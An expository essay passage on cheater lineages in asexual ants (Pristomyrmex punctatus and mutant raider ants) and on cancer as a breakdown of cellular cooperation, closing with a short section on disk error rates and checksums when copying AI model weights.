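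## Asexual ants: cheater lineages born inside the colony

Unlike the Cape clone, which exploits colonies of another subspecies, cheaters in two species of asexual ant exploit the population they came from. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, the cheater lineage is old and moves between wild colonies. In the clonal raider ant, researchers found a similar mutant in a laboratory stock only a few generations after it arose, early enough to look for the genetic change behind it.

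### Large ants that lay and hardly work

*P. punctatus* has no queens. Every female works and can lay unfertilised eggs that grow into daughters. Young ants stay in the nest to lay eggs and tend the brood, while older ones go out for food.

Some colonies also contain larger females, which have more ovarioles and do little except lay eggs. These females would not be cheaters if they had the same genes as the small ants. They would be much like ordinary queens, and the small ants would lose nothing genetically by working for them.

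Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2008), in *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, compared the two types at four genetic markers. They found 30 combinations of marker variants, one of which occurred only in large ants, across four generations sampled between 2001 and 2008. The large ants also reproduce asexually, so this combination marks a separate lineage that passes cheating on to its offspring.

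The lineage seems to descend from ordinary workers of the same species. Judging by mitochondrial DNA, which ants inherit from their mothers, the large and small ants in the study population are more closely related to each other than to small ants from another population. This evidence doesn't identify the colony where the lineage began or the mutation that started it.

Most related species have queens with wings and three simple eyes on top of the head. The large *Pristomyrmex* have rudimentary wings and up to three of these eyes. Some of the working genotypes also produce large ants, presumably when a larva gets more food. The species has probably kept part of an old programme for making queens, which a mutation in the cheater lineage made much easier to trigger.

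### Cheaters with workers, and cheaters alone

In *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies*, Dobata and Tsuji (2013) assembled colonies with different proportions of cheaters and workers and kept them under the same conditions for 64 days. Otsuki (2023) reports in *A mathematical model on the ratio of free-riders* that cheaters always survived better and had more offspring each than the workers in their own colony. But survival and offspring numbers fell as the proportion of cheaters rose, and colonies made up only of cheaters produced no offspring.

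The pattern matches the ten-member example in the first section, except that groups containing only cheaters have no offspring. These ants are therefore obligate cheaters. Field observations also fit this pattern, since workers reproduce less in colonies with a higher proportion of large ants.

The experiment also shows how the cheaters harm the workers. About 10 per cent of the ants in a colony worked outside, whatever the proportion of cheaters, and almost none of those were cheaters. In a colony of 100 ants, almost all of the 10 working outside would therefore come from the 50 non-cheaters if half the colony were cheaters, and from only 25 if three-quarters were. Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013) reports that ants working outside had a lower survival rate and died from overwork as they did the cheaters' share of the work.

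The ants make up for the work the cheaters don't do, whereas the slime-mould cooperators let the stalk shorten. The ants' extra work maintains the shared good for longer, but it also feeds the cheaters.

Should the workers respond this way? Otsuki's model assumes that foragers bring in food and that breeders turn it into offspring with diminishing returns. Without cheaters, the share of foragers that produces the most offspring is

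1/(1 + √C)

where C is the food each forager brings in, divided by the amount at which a breeder reaches half her maximum output. The formula gives 10 per cent when C is 81. If half the colony then consists of cheaters that each eat twice as much as a breeder, the best share of foragers among the workers rises to 16 per cent. If they eat four times as much, it rises to nearly 20 per cent, about what the experiment implies for such a colony. Sending out more workers may therefore be the best response available. Even so, the number of offspring per worker falls by about a quarter in the last case.

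In the model, when C is below 1, the best share of foragers falls as cheaters become more common. Otsuki concludes that the workers in the experiment were probably efficient at turning food into offspring, and suggests that they might respond differently in bad weather or when food is scarce.

### How the lineage outlives its colonies

A cheater lineage that stayed in one colony would soon destroy it. If the ratio of cheaters to workers doubled every generation, cheaters would go from 1 per cent of the colony to 90 per cent in about ten generations. Yet Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues estimate from genetic data that all the cheaters in their field population belong to one lineage, which has lasted for 200 to 9,200 generations (*Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, 2011). The estimate is very rough, but even 200 generations is far longer than a lineage confined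 to one colony could last.

The cheaters survive by spreading to new colonies. Researchers have found the same lineage in several colonies whose workers had different genotypes, and Otsuki notes that cheaters move between colonies more than workers do. As with the Cape clone, the lineage persists if it spreads from each colony it ruins to at least one more.

If cheaters moved between colonies too much, they could infect every colony and wipe out the whole population, including themselves. Dobata and colleagues think that limited movement prevents this. In the population they studied, colonies further apart differ more genetically, which suggests that ants rarely travel far.

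Colonies also keep most cheaters out. *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes tests in which researchers introduced a marked ant into a host colony and filmed its first encounters. The ant was a cheater, a forager or nurse from another colony, or a nurse from the host colony. The researchers scored the encounters without knowing, as far as possible, which type of ant it was, and checked after one hour and after 24 hours whether it was alive and inside the nest.

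Only 6.7 per cent of the cheaters got into host colonies. The hosts attacked them as they would any foreign ant, and the cheaters showed no special behaviour to avoid attack. Parasites that belong to a different species from their hosts often disguise themselves chemically or behaviourally, so these cheaters may be at an early stage of parasitism.

A success rate of 6.7 per cent may still be enough, because a single cheater can establish the lineage in a new nest without a mate. On average, 15 cheaters from a doomed colony would have to try to enter other nests for one to succeed. Her daughters grow up among the host's workers, who presumably accept them as nestmates. Recognition therefore helps protect a colony at its entrance but probably does little about cheaters born inside.

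The barrier may also change with experience. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* reports that adult ants can learn to tolerate foreigners through repeated exposure, which would help a persistent intruder. In *P. punctatus*, however, colonies are more hostile to neighbouring colonies than to distant ones, apparently because they have encountered their neighbours before. If cheaters rarely travel far, they will mostly try to enter the colonies most hostile to them.

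The name "cheater lineage born inside the colony" only partly fits *P. punctatus*. The lineage arose from cooperators, but the colonies it now lives in often contain several worker genotypes besides its own. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* lists the species among those in which unrelated individuals cooperate. A cheater that enters a new colony is thus an outsider there.

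### Winged mutants in a laboratory stock

The raider-ant mutants arose among their own clonemates. Normal raider ants are all wingless workers, but *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of socially parasitic ants* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory colony in which some pupae and young adults had prominent wings. To test whether the wings were inherited, the researchers swapped eggs between winged and normal ants. Every egg grew into the same type of adult as the ant that laid it, even when the other type raised it.

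The mutants have more ovarioles than normal ants and larger eyes (most normal raider ants have no eyes). They are only 4.2 per cent longer on average, whereas queens in two related species are 16 to 22 per cent longer than workers. Even mutants of the same length as normal ants have queen-like features. The mutation seems to produce a queen's anatomy at a worker's size, unlike in the large *Pristomyrmex*, which look like queens because they grow large.

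The mutants also work less. Colonies of 16 mutants raided as often as colonies of 16 normal ants, but with an average of 3.9 ants per raid instead of 8.8. In colonies that were half mutant, normal scouts started 54 raids and mutant scouts 12, and mutants made up 29 per cent of the ants that took part. But larvae survived as well in the care of mutants as in the care of normal ants.

### How two different copies became the same

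Trible and colleagues sequenced the genomes of two mutants and 15 normal ants from the same asexual line. Of 168,819 variable positions, only 400 consistently distinguished the mutants, and 364 of those were on chromosome 13. At all 364, normal ants carried two different versions and the mutants carried two copies of the same one. Biologists call such a change loss of heterozygosity. It also happens occasionally in Cape honeybee clones, and in the raider ant it most likely went as follows:

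1. A normal ant has two different copies of chromosome 13, which can be called A and B.
2. While one ant was making an egg, the two copies swapped a segment. Some of the resulting chromosomes had the swap and others did not.
3. The egg received one chromosome of each kind. Along a stretch of about 2.25 million DNA letters, which contains 186 genes, both of its chromosomes now carried B.
4. Any effects of B that A had masked could now appear. The daughter passed the same pair of chromosomes to her own daughters, which had no A version left to restore.

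The sequencing also supports this account over a deletion, because the mutants had as much DNA from this stretch as normal ants did. Every position in the stretch matched one of the parent line's two versions, so no new mutation had altered the sequence.

If this change caused the wings and the behaviour, the mutant needed no new gene sequence, because its normal nestmates already carried the same sequences in a combination that had no visible effect. B may be an old form of the chromosome that produced parasites in the species' sexual ancestors whenever an ant inherited two copies. The copies of chromosome 13 differ by at least one large reversed segment and in many other ways. In some other ant species, similar blocks of genes that are inherited together control how colonies are organised.

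The stretch also contains 24 of the species' 27 *CYP9* genes, whose enzymes probably help process the hormone that controls moulting. Ants acquire their adult form during metamorphosis, so a change in this hormone could affect wings, eyes and ovaries together.

But the link isn't proven. The mutants also differed from normal ants by 28 small mutations elsewhere in the genome. Nine were new single-letter changes and the rest were losses of heterozygosity. At about 1.6 new single-letter changes per generation, nine would take five or six generations to build up, so the researchers think the mutants arose in their laboratory. None of the 28 mutations looked like a good candidate for the cause, but the researchers can't rule them out by crossing mutants with normal ants, because the ants don't mate. A second mutant line that had independently lost the A version of the same stretch would be strong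 evidence for the link.

Loss of heterozygosity causes a different problem for a clone than an ordinary mutation does, because every normal ant carries the hidden B version. Starting each colony from one normal ant would leave existing mutants behind, but the same cheater could arise repeatedly. It could also go unnoticed. In their first tests, which used a few variable markers, Trible and colleagues found the mutants identical to their normal nestmates.

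### Twice the eggs, but no larger share

Each mutant lays 0.43 eggs a day, compared with 0.19 for a normal ant. If mutants made up 10 per cent of a colony, they would lay about 20 per cent of its eggs. But in colonies where mutants were a minority, their share of the young ants produced was not significantly larger than their share of the colony. On these figures, a mutant egg is about 44 per cent as likely as a normal one to become an adult.

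Mutant larvae survived as well as normal ones when all the brood was mutant, but worse when half the brood was normal, so normal larvae seem to outcompete them. Many mutants also died while emerging from the pupa, possibly because their bulky wings made it hard to shed the skin. All the mutants survived this stage when they made up at most 10 per cent of the pupae, but only about half did when they were in the majority. Normal pupae nearly always survived.

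It is therefore debatable whether the mutants are cheaters in the usual sense. They work less and lay more eggs, but there is no clear evidence that they increase their share of the colony. The experiment could still have missed a small advantage. A gain of 5 per cent per generation, for example, would be hard to detect in one generation but would more than double the ratio of mutants to normal ants in 15.

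Trible and colleagues call the mutants obligate parasites because they depend on normal ants to survive. The evidence for this is less direct than for *Pristomyrmex*, whose cheaters produced nothing when alone. When normal ants cared for an all-mutant brood, the extra eggs roughly made up for the deaths at emergence. But an all-mutant colony would have to feed that brood with raiding parties less than half the normal size.

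Policing did not obviously restrain the mutants either. Raider ants attack nestmates that lay eggs out of step with the colony's cycle, but the researchers saw no aggression from normal ants while they reared mutants. The mutants may keep to the cycle, or attacks may be too rare to show up in small laboratory colonies.

More than a dozen ant lineages have evolved into workerless parasites that live in the colonies of close relatives. E. O. Wilson argued in 1971 that such parasites must first have separated from their hosts and passed through a stage when they could still live alone. The raider-ant mutants suggest that a single genetic change can produce much of the parasite's body and behaviour inside its own colony, but they don't show that such a mutant would last in the wild.

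### How far "social cancer" fits

The article *Cancer* uses "social cancer", a term it credits to Oldroyd, for selfish reproduction by members of a group, and applies it to the Cape clone and the *Pristomyrmex* cheaters. That definition is too broad to be very useful, since it would include every ordinary honeybee worker that lays an egg. A narrower comparison works better, in which the *Pristomyrmex* lineage resembles a tumour because it descends from cooperators, multiplies by copying itself, and damages the group that feeds it.

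Most cancers arise anew in each patient and die with that patient, but the *Pristomyrmex* cheaters are a single lineage that has moved from colony to colony for at least hundreds of generations. In this they resemble the few tumours that spread between animals. Selection can therefore favour cheaters that are better at entering new colonies, whereas an ordinary tumour gains nothing from being able to infect another body.

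The raider-ant mutants also differ from a tumour in that they don't seem to outgrow the normal ants around them. Their closest resemblance to cancer may be genetic. Trible and colleagues point out that many human cancers also contain stretches of chromosome where two different copies have become the same. In a body, this can happen when an ordinary cell divides, rather than when an egg is made, and it can remove the only working copy of a gene that limited the cell's growth.

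## Cancer: cells that stop cooperating inside a clonal body

An animal's body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells begin with the same protection against cheaters as an amoeba colony that starts from one cell. But a human body is far larger than a fruiting body, lasts for decades and keeps replacing its cells. By old age it contains many slightly different lineages, some of which have multiplied at their neighbours' expense. A lineage that forms a useless mass is a tumour. It becomes a cancer when it invades surrounding tissue or spreads to other organs.

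### How one cell becomes many lineages

A somatic mutation is a change to the DNA of a body cell. The cell's descendants inherit it, but the animal's offspring do not.

Growth alone produces a fair number of these changes. Ian Hatton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells, which takes about 45 doublings from a single egg. In the early embryo, each cell gains roughly one to three new single-letter changes per division. If that rate held throughout growth, a typical adult cell would carry between 45 and 135 of them.

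Replacing old cells adds many more. Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimated in 2021 that the body makes about 330 billion new cells a day, most of them blood cells, or nearly 10^16 over 80 years. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* estimates that each cell in the lining of the oesophagus (the gullet) gains about 40 mutations a year. *The Impact of Environmental and Endogenous Damage on Somatic Mutation Load* found at least 600 mutations in each fibroblast, a common type of skin cell. A person has about 10^12 fibroblasts, which together carry about 6 × 10^14 mutations, or 100,000 for every letter of a cell's six-billion-letter genome. Many of these are copies that related cells inherited from a common ancestor, but most possible single-letter changes probably exist somewhere in an adult's skin.

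Two cells with 2,000 mutations each still match at more than 99.9999 per cent of their DNA, but cheating depends on the gene that has changed.

Cancer isn't universal, despite so many mutant cells, partly because one mutation is rarely enough to cause it. Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters at which a change would disable it. In a cell with 2,000 random mutations, the chance that a particular copy of the gene is broken is 1,000 × 2,000 / 6 billion, or one in 3,000. A cell has two copies, and the chance that both are broken is one in 9 million. In a tissue of 10 billion cells, about 1,100 would have lost the gene completely. But if a cell had to lose two such genes to become cancerous, the chance per cell would be one in 81 trillion, and only about one person in 8,000 would have such a cell.

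This protection disappears if losing the first gene helps a cell multiply. If cells without the first gene spread until they made up a tenth of the tissue, about 110 of them would also have lost the second. A spreading clone therefore raises the risk of cancer even if it does no harm itself, because later mutations have more cells in which to occur.

### Five kinds of cooperation and how tumours break them

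*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) divides cooperation among body cells into five kinds and describes cancer as cheating on them.

| What cells normally do | What tumour cells do |
|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Divide without the usual signals and ignore signals to stop |
| Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | Survive when they should die |
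| Specialise and do one tissue's work | Stay unspecialised or lose their specialisation |
| Share food and oxygen through common transport | Use up more than their share and induce new blood vessels to grow towards them |
| Maintain the shared surroundings, including the protein mesh between cells | Break down the mesh, which lets them invade, and acidify the area with waste |

The third kind is closest to cheating in slime moulds. Many specialised cells can't divide any more, much as an amoeba that becomes stalk leaves no spores. A cell that fails to specialise can still divide while other cells do the tissue's work.

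Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer-like growths in all the major groups in which complex bodies evolved, including animals, fungi, plants and several kinds of algae. They found failures of specialisation in every form of multicellular life. Pathologists already grade tumours by how much specialisation remains, yet the standard list of "hallmarks of cancer" left it out in 2015. (A 2022 revision added it.)

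Some of the evidence from other species is weak. For example, a tumour reported in a sea cucumber may have been an odd outgrowth of the gut. Researchers also usually have to infer cheating from how the tissue looks. A lump shows that cells have divided too much or died too little, but not which.

### Normal tissue full of mutants

Until about ten years ago, researchers knew cancer mutations mainly from tumours. Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, looked for them in healthy skin. They took 234 tiny samples from skin removed during surgery for drooping eyelids in four people aged 55 to 73. They sequenced 74 cancer genes about 500 times over, which let them detect a mutation in as few as 1 per cent of a sample's cells.

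Researchers found 3,760 mutations in skin that looked and worked normally. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the cells carried at least one "driver", a mutation that helps a clone expand, and there were about 140 drivers per square centimetre.

Eyelid skin might have been a special case because sunlight damages it, so Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, repeated the work on 844 esophagus samples from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. Cells from donors in their twenties had at least several hundred mutations each, and those from the oldest donors had more than 2,000. These counts were about a tenth of those in eyelid skin of similar age, but driver mutations were more common, which suggests stronger selection.

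The evidence for selection comes from comparing mutations that alter a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. Both kinds arise by chance, but only the first can normally help a clone grow. In the oesophagus, mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected by chance. Thus 7.6 of every 8.6 such mutations, or 88 per cent, were detectable only because they helped their clone spread.

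Hall, Jones and Hall (2019), in *Relating evolutionary selection and mutant clonal dynamics in normal epithelia*, showed that clone sizes can fit pure chance even when selection is acting, because a fitter clone in a crowded tissue soon runs out of room. An earlier analysis of the eyelid data had found such a fit, with no advantage for any clone. The genetic evidence for selection is therefore a better guide than clone sizes alone.

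Two genes stood out in the oesophagus:

| Gene | Cells with a mutation, middle-aged and older donors | Squamous cancers of the oesophagus with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| *NOTCH1* | 12 to 80% | about 10% |
| *TP53* | 2 to 37% | over 90% |

*NOTCH1* helps make cells specialise, so cells without it tend to keep dividing. In nearly every sample where one *NOTCH1* mutation predominated, the other copy of the gene was also lost, usually because the cell had replaced it with a duplicate of the mutated one. This is the same kind of change as in the winged raider ants, and it makes losing both copies far easier than assumed in the arithmetic above.

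Cells with *NOTCH1* mutations rarely become cancers. Cancers of the oesophagus seem to arise mostly from cells that still have the gene. In *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) found that losing the gene impairs tumour growth in mice. *Cell competition* describes mice in which mutants with blocked Notch signalling replaced the whole lining of the oesophagus. More than a year later, the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours. Once no normal cells remained, the mutants went back to producing dividing and specialised cells in equal numbers.

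Compared with many oesophageal cancers, the cells in these patches also have about a tenth as many mutations and fewer driver mutations, and their chromosomes are mostly intact. A clone can therefore outcompete other clones in a tissue while still performing the tissue's normal function.

### Limits on division

The body's simplest restraint on cancer is to discard most of its cells. In the oesophagus, only cells in the bottom layer divide. On average, half of the new cells stay there, and the rest specialise, move up and fall off, taking any mutations with them. A mutation can persist only if some descendants of the cell carrying it stay in the bottom layer.

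Most human cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the protective caps on their chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten at each division until the cell stops dividing. Cells grown in a dish usually stop after about 50 divisions. This limit can keep a tumour small because many tumour cells die. If 40 per cent of the new cells died in each round, the tumour would grow by only a fifth each time, and 50 rounds would turn one cell into about 9,000, a barely visible speck. If no cells died, 50 rounds would produce 10^15 cells, roughly a tonne of tissue.

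Most human cancers escape this limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, note that rodent species heavier than 10 kilograms keep telomerase suppressed in their body cells. This fits the idea that larger bodies need stricter limits.

### Self-destruction of damaged cells

The gene *TP53* encodes p53, a protein that builds up when a cell's DNA is damaged. The protein stops the cell from dividing, which gives the cell time to repair the DNA, and can trigger the cell's death if the damage is severe.

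When a damaged cell dies, the body loses little and avoids a possible tumour. A clonal ant colony similarly loses little when it kills one worker.

This arrangement is vulnerable because each cell has to police itself. A mutation that disables *TP53* removes the restraint on the cell that carries it, which helps explain why over 90 per cent of squamous cancers in the oesophagus have such a mutation. People born with one faulty copy of the gene, a condition called Li-Fraumeni syndrome, have a very high lifetime risk of cancer.

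### Removal by the immune system

Immune cells come closer to policing in the sense used for bees and ants, because they kill other cells. Body cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and T cells attack cells with unfamiliar fragments, which can come from a virus or a mutated gene. Other immune cells attack cells that display too few fragments.

People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant get about twice as many cancers as the general population. This is good evidence that the immune system prevents some cancers, but the doubling overstates how much it suppresses mutant cells, because viruses cause many of the extra cases. Immune cells can also help tumours. Aktipis and colleagues point out that tumours often benefit from inflammation, which normally helps the body deal with injury and infection.

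### Competition between clones

Neighbouring cells can remove a mutant without help from immune cells. *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis* describes how healthy cells in the gut and pancreas of mice squeeze out living neighbours with a mutation in the cancer gene *Ras*. But other mutants, called "supercompetitors", displace healthy cells.

Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021) found that supercompetitors can also protect a tissue (*Precancer*, published as *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*). They gave mice drinking water with diethylnitrosamine, a chemical in tobacco smoke that causes mutations. Ten days after treatment ended, each oesophagus contained hundreds of microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells, but most of these tumours vanished over the next few months.

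The researchers worked through the possible explanations:

- The tumour cells weren't dying unusually often or dividing too slowly.
- Mice without a working immune response lost their tumours at the same rate as normal mice, so immune cells weren't responsible.
- When the researchers switched on a highly competitive mutation in some of the normal-looking cells around the tumours, the tumours disappeared faster, and the loss rose with the spread of the new clones.
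- A drug that blocked Notch signalling throughout the tissue slowed the loss, presumably because the surrounding *Notch1* mutants no longer had an advantage over the tumours.

The last two tests strongly support competition because they changed it in opposite directions and the tumours responded as expected. Colom and colleagues did not test whether the same happens in people, but they found similar tiny growths in healthy human oesophagus. The low frequency of *NOTCH1* mutations in human cancers would also be consistent with the same process in people.

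The protective clones are mutants competing for space, not policing for the body's benefit, and they push out tumours just as they push out normal cells. They also select for tumours that can resist them. Of the tumours that survived for a year, over 98 per cent had a mutation in *Notch1* or in *Atp2a2*, another gene under positive selection. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* mentions an argument that many tumour mutations mainly serve to hide a weakness that would otherwise make the cells lose to their neighbours.

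### Peto's paradox

Within a species, larger and older individuals get more cancer, as expected if every cell can start one. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that cancer is more common in taller people and in older people. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that this pattern does not hold between species. A human has 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives 30 times as long, yet does not get vastly more cancer (Compton, Vincze and colleagues 2025, *Paradoxical indeed*).

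If a cancer needs k changes in one cell, and each occurs at a steady low rate u, the chance that a cell has all of them by age t is about (ut)^k. Living 30 times as long would then multiply each cell's risk by 30^k, which is 810,000 when k is 4. Also having 1,000 times as many cells would raise the expected difference in risk for the whole body to a factor of 810 million.

Part of the explanation is that the cells of long-lived animals mutate more slowly. In *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (2022), Alex Cagan and colleagues sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 16 species. Each crypt is a small pocket of gut lining whose cells descend from one recent stem cell. Mouse cells gained about 796 single-letter changes a year and human cells about 47. At those rates, a mouse cell would collect about 3,000 changes over a lifespan of nearly four years, and a human cell about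 3,800 over 80 years. Across all 16 species, lifespans differed about 30-fold, but the number of mutations at the end of life differed only about threefold.

On these figures, the factor of 810,000 for a longer life nearly disappears, but the factor of 1,000 for more cells remains. After Cagan and colleagues adjusted for lifespan, larger species did not have lower mutation rates. Their data came from one tissue, and the correlation doesn't show why the rates differ. Selection may have favoured lower rates because they prevent cancer, or because they slow other kinds of ageing.

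Large animals also burn less energy per gram, which may reduce damage to their DNA. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* lists this among the proposed explanations. Total energy use rises with body mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 1,000 times heavier uses about a sixth as much per gram. Even if mutation fell in proportion, this could offset a 1,000-fold difference in cell number only if a cancer needed about four changes. Cagan's result also suggests that mutation does not fall with size in this way.

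### Elephants and p53

Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans have one (counting each pair of chromosomes once). In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues exposed white blood cells to radiation. About 15 per cent of elephant cells destroyed themselves, compared with 7 per cent of cells from healthy people and 3 per cent from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome.

This order would be expected if more working copies made cells die more readily. But comparing the three groups isn't a controlled experiment, since elephants and humans differ in many other genes. Most of the extra copies are also shortened, so 20 copies do not produce 20 times as much working p53.

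It isn't certain that elephants get unusually little cancer. Compton and colleagues cite two surveys of Asian elephants that found tumours of any kind in about 41 per cent of animals. One survey found malignant tumours in 0.4 per cent of animals, and the other found them in 14.6 per cent.

### Surveys that disagree

Researchers have used zoo records to test Peto's paradox in hundreds of species. A 2022 survey by Orsolya Vincze and colleagues covered up to 191 mammal species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body size.

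Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. They analysed post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found more malignant tumours in larger species in all four groups. For birds and mammals, the slope relating malignant tumours to body mass was 0.126 on a logarithmic scale. Under the interpretation that gives the largest effect, a species 1,000 times heavier would have about 2.4 times as many malignant tumours per animal examined.

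That is evidence against the paradox as Butler and colleagues defined it, which is that size and cancer are not linked. Compton and colleagues replied that Peto's puzzle was the absence of a huge difference, and Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. They seem right, since a factor of 2.4 is far short of the predicted 1,000-fold increase. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as their size changed. They estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer risk expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

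Dujon and colleagues then reanalysed seven datasets. Malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals and amphibians, but deaths from cancer were less common in larger mammals. Both results could be true if large mammals get slightly more cancers but survive them better, or die of something else first. The results could also be noise, because most surveys require only 20 examined animals per species. If a tenth of a species gets cancer, a sample of 20 will contain no cases 12 per cent of the time.

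The dispute continued into 2026, after Butler's group applied a similar model to the rate at which new species form. In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) argued that the model was deeply flawed because it adds a fixed number of tumours however many animals were examined. Using their own method, they found no link between cancer and past changes in body size. In *Reply to Compton et al*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2026) answered with a second model, based on proportions instead of counts. They again found more malignant tumours in heavier species, with a slope of 0.193 compared with 0.172 in the first model.

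The criticism of the count model looks weak, because effects in such models normally multiply rather than add. Compton and colleagues' objection to the evolutionary explanation is stronger. Butler's measure records how fast body size changed but not whether it increased or decreased, and a small species with large ancestors might have inherited strong defences that it no longer needs.

### Cancers that outlived their first body

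A few cancers have outlived their first host because their living cells move from one animal to another.

| Hosts | How the cells spread | Known lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Mating | One, from a dog that lived roughly 4,000 to 8,500 years ago |
| Tasmanian devils | Biting | Two, first seen in 1996 and 2014 |
| Clams, mussels and cockles | Probably through seawater | Several, at least one of which came from another species |

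An ordinary tumour's DNA matches its host's, apart from new mutations. Genetic tests found that tumours from different animals with these diseases matched each other, which showed that the cancer cells had passed between animals. Researchers had known of the shellfish disease for decades without realising this. In their 2015 review, Aktipis and colleagues listed it in 15 species and described the origin of the cells as unclear. In some populations of softshell clam, up to 95 per cent of the animals had it in autumn.

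Like a transplanted organ, the cells must avoid rejection to survive in a new host. The first devil cancer does this largely by switching off the genes for the surface molecules that T cells inspect. In experiments, dogs often reject their tumour, but usually only after it has had months to spread.

A transmissible cancer is an obligate cheater, because its cells can't build the animal that feeds them. Every puppy starts free of it, since a fertilised egg contains no tumour cells. The lineage therefore has to keep infecting new dogs, as the *Pristomyrmex* cheaters have to keep entering new colonies. The Tasmanian devil cancers kill most of their hosts and have greatly reduced the population. Their cells still reach new animals because devils often bite each other, especially when they mate.

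### Is a tumour a cheater or a breakdown?

One objection to calling cancer a form of cheating is that a tumour is a malfunction, not an evolved strategy. Selection has shaped the Cape honeybee parasite's lineage over many generations of exploiting hosts, whereas an ordinary tumour arises when random damage disables a cell's controls, and that cell's descendants die with the patient.

Aktipis and colleagues partly accept this. They define cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheater an advantage, and say explicitly that it need not be an evolved strategy. Likewise, the *fbxA* amoeba and the *Pseudomonas* mutants without LasR have merely lost a working gene but still count as cheaters.

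Selection also acts inside the body. The excess of protein-altering mutations in normal tissue shows that some clones spread because of what their mutations do, and the surviving tumours in Colom's mice were not a random sample of those that had formed. Selection explains why certain mutations, which can arise from random damage, are so common in the tumours that last. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cells in advanced tumours may evolve to cooperate, with some releasing growth factors that help the others. If so, tumours could have cheaters of their own, but this is still a hypothesis.

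The definition is awkward because only a clone that both gains an advantage and stops contributing fits it well, and most mutants in a healthy body don't do both. Most of the microscopic tumours in Colom's mice stopped cooperating but were outcompeted, so they gained no lasting advantage and were hardly cheaters. The *NOTCH1* mutants around them did gain an advantage, but they kept forming a working lining.

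Transmissible cancers are the best candidates for adapted cheaters, because selection on them doesn't end when the host dies. Yet when Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues sequenced 546 transmissible tumours from dogs around the world in 2019, they found little sign that selection was still favouring new mutations. Most mutations since the lineage began to spread seem to have accumulated by chance. The tumour may have acquired most of what it needed early on and adapted little since.

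## AI copies: does exact copying remove the mutations that produce cheaters?

Tumours, winged raider ants and non-fruiting amoebae all began when a cell passed on its DNA imperfectly. Software may avoid this problem. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends mainly on a long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A company trains the model once, copies the weights to many computers and runs thousands of instances. If every copy is exact, copying can't produce a cheater. But people change models on purpose, and some of those changes pass to further copies.

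### Copying errors in cells and in files

Cells in an early human embryo copy their DNA with only a few errors per division. A large model might have a trillion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits (2 terabytes).

In *Silent Corruptions*, a talk about data storage at the physics laboratory CERN, Kelemen (2007) quoted the error rates that disk specifications allow, which were one wrong bit in 10^14 for a desktop disk and one in 10^15 for a more expensive "enterprise" disk. At the lower rate, if nobody detected the errors, a copy of the model would contain 0.016 wrong bits on average, or about one wrong bit in every 60 copies.

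The real rate was higher. On about 3,500 computers, CERN ran a program that wrote a known pattern to disk and read it back. In 41 petabytes of data, it found about 1,000 silent corruptions, which are changes that trigger no error message.

| What is copied | Error rate | Errors per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, one cell division | 2 to 5 × 10^-10 per letter | 1 to 3 |
| Model file, at the assumed rate | 10^-15 per bit | 0.016 |
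| Model file, at CERN's measured rate | 3 × 10^-15 incidents per bit | 0.05 incidents |

The last row understates the damage, because a single incident can replace a 64-kilobyte block with old data from elsewhere on the disk. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports another total from CERN, where 128 megabytes out of 97 petabytes were permanently corrupted. That is about one byte in 800 million, which is no better than the accuracy of DNA copying in a dividing cell.

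The advantage of digital copying therefore comes mostly from checking. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer discards the copy and makes another. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a randomly damaged file would still match is about one in 10^77.

In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues studied records from 1.53 million disks over 41 months, in storage systems that kept a checksum with every 4-kilobyte block. The checksums detected about 400,000 corrupted blocks, on 0.86 per cent of the cheaper disks and 0.065 per cent of the enterprise ones. The systems could usually restore the data from other disks.

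Block checksums miss some errors. For example, a disk may report that it has saved new data when it has left the old data in place, and the old block still matches its own checksum. Comparing a checksum of the whole finished file with the original's would catch this too.

Engineers can check every new copy of an AI against the original file, so the thousandth generation of copies need not contain more errors than the first. A cell can't do this, because once a mutation is on both strands of its DNA, the cell has no unchanged original to check against.

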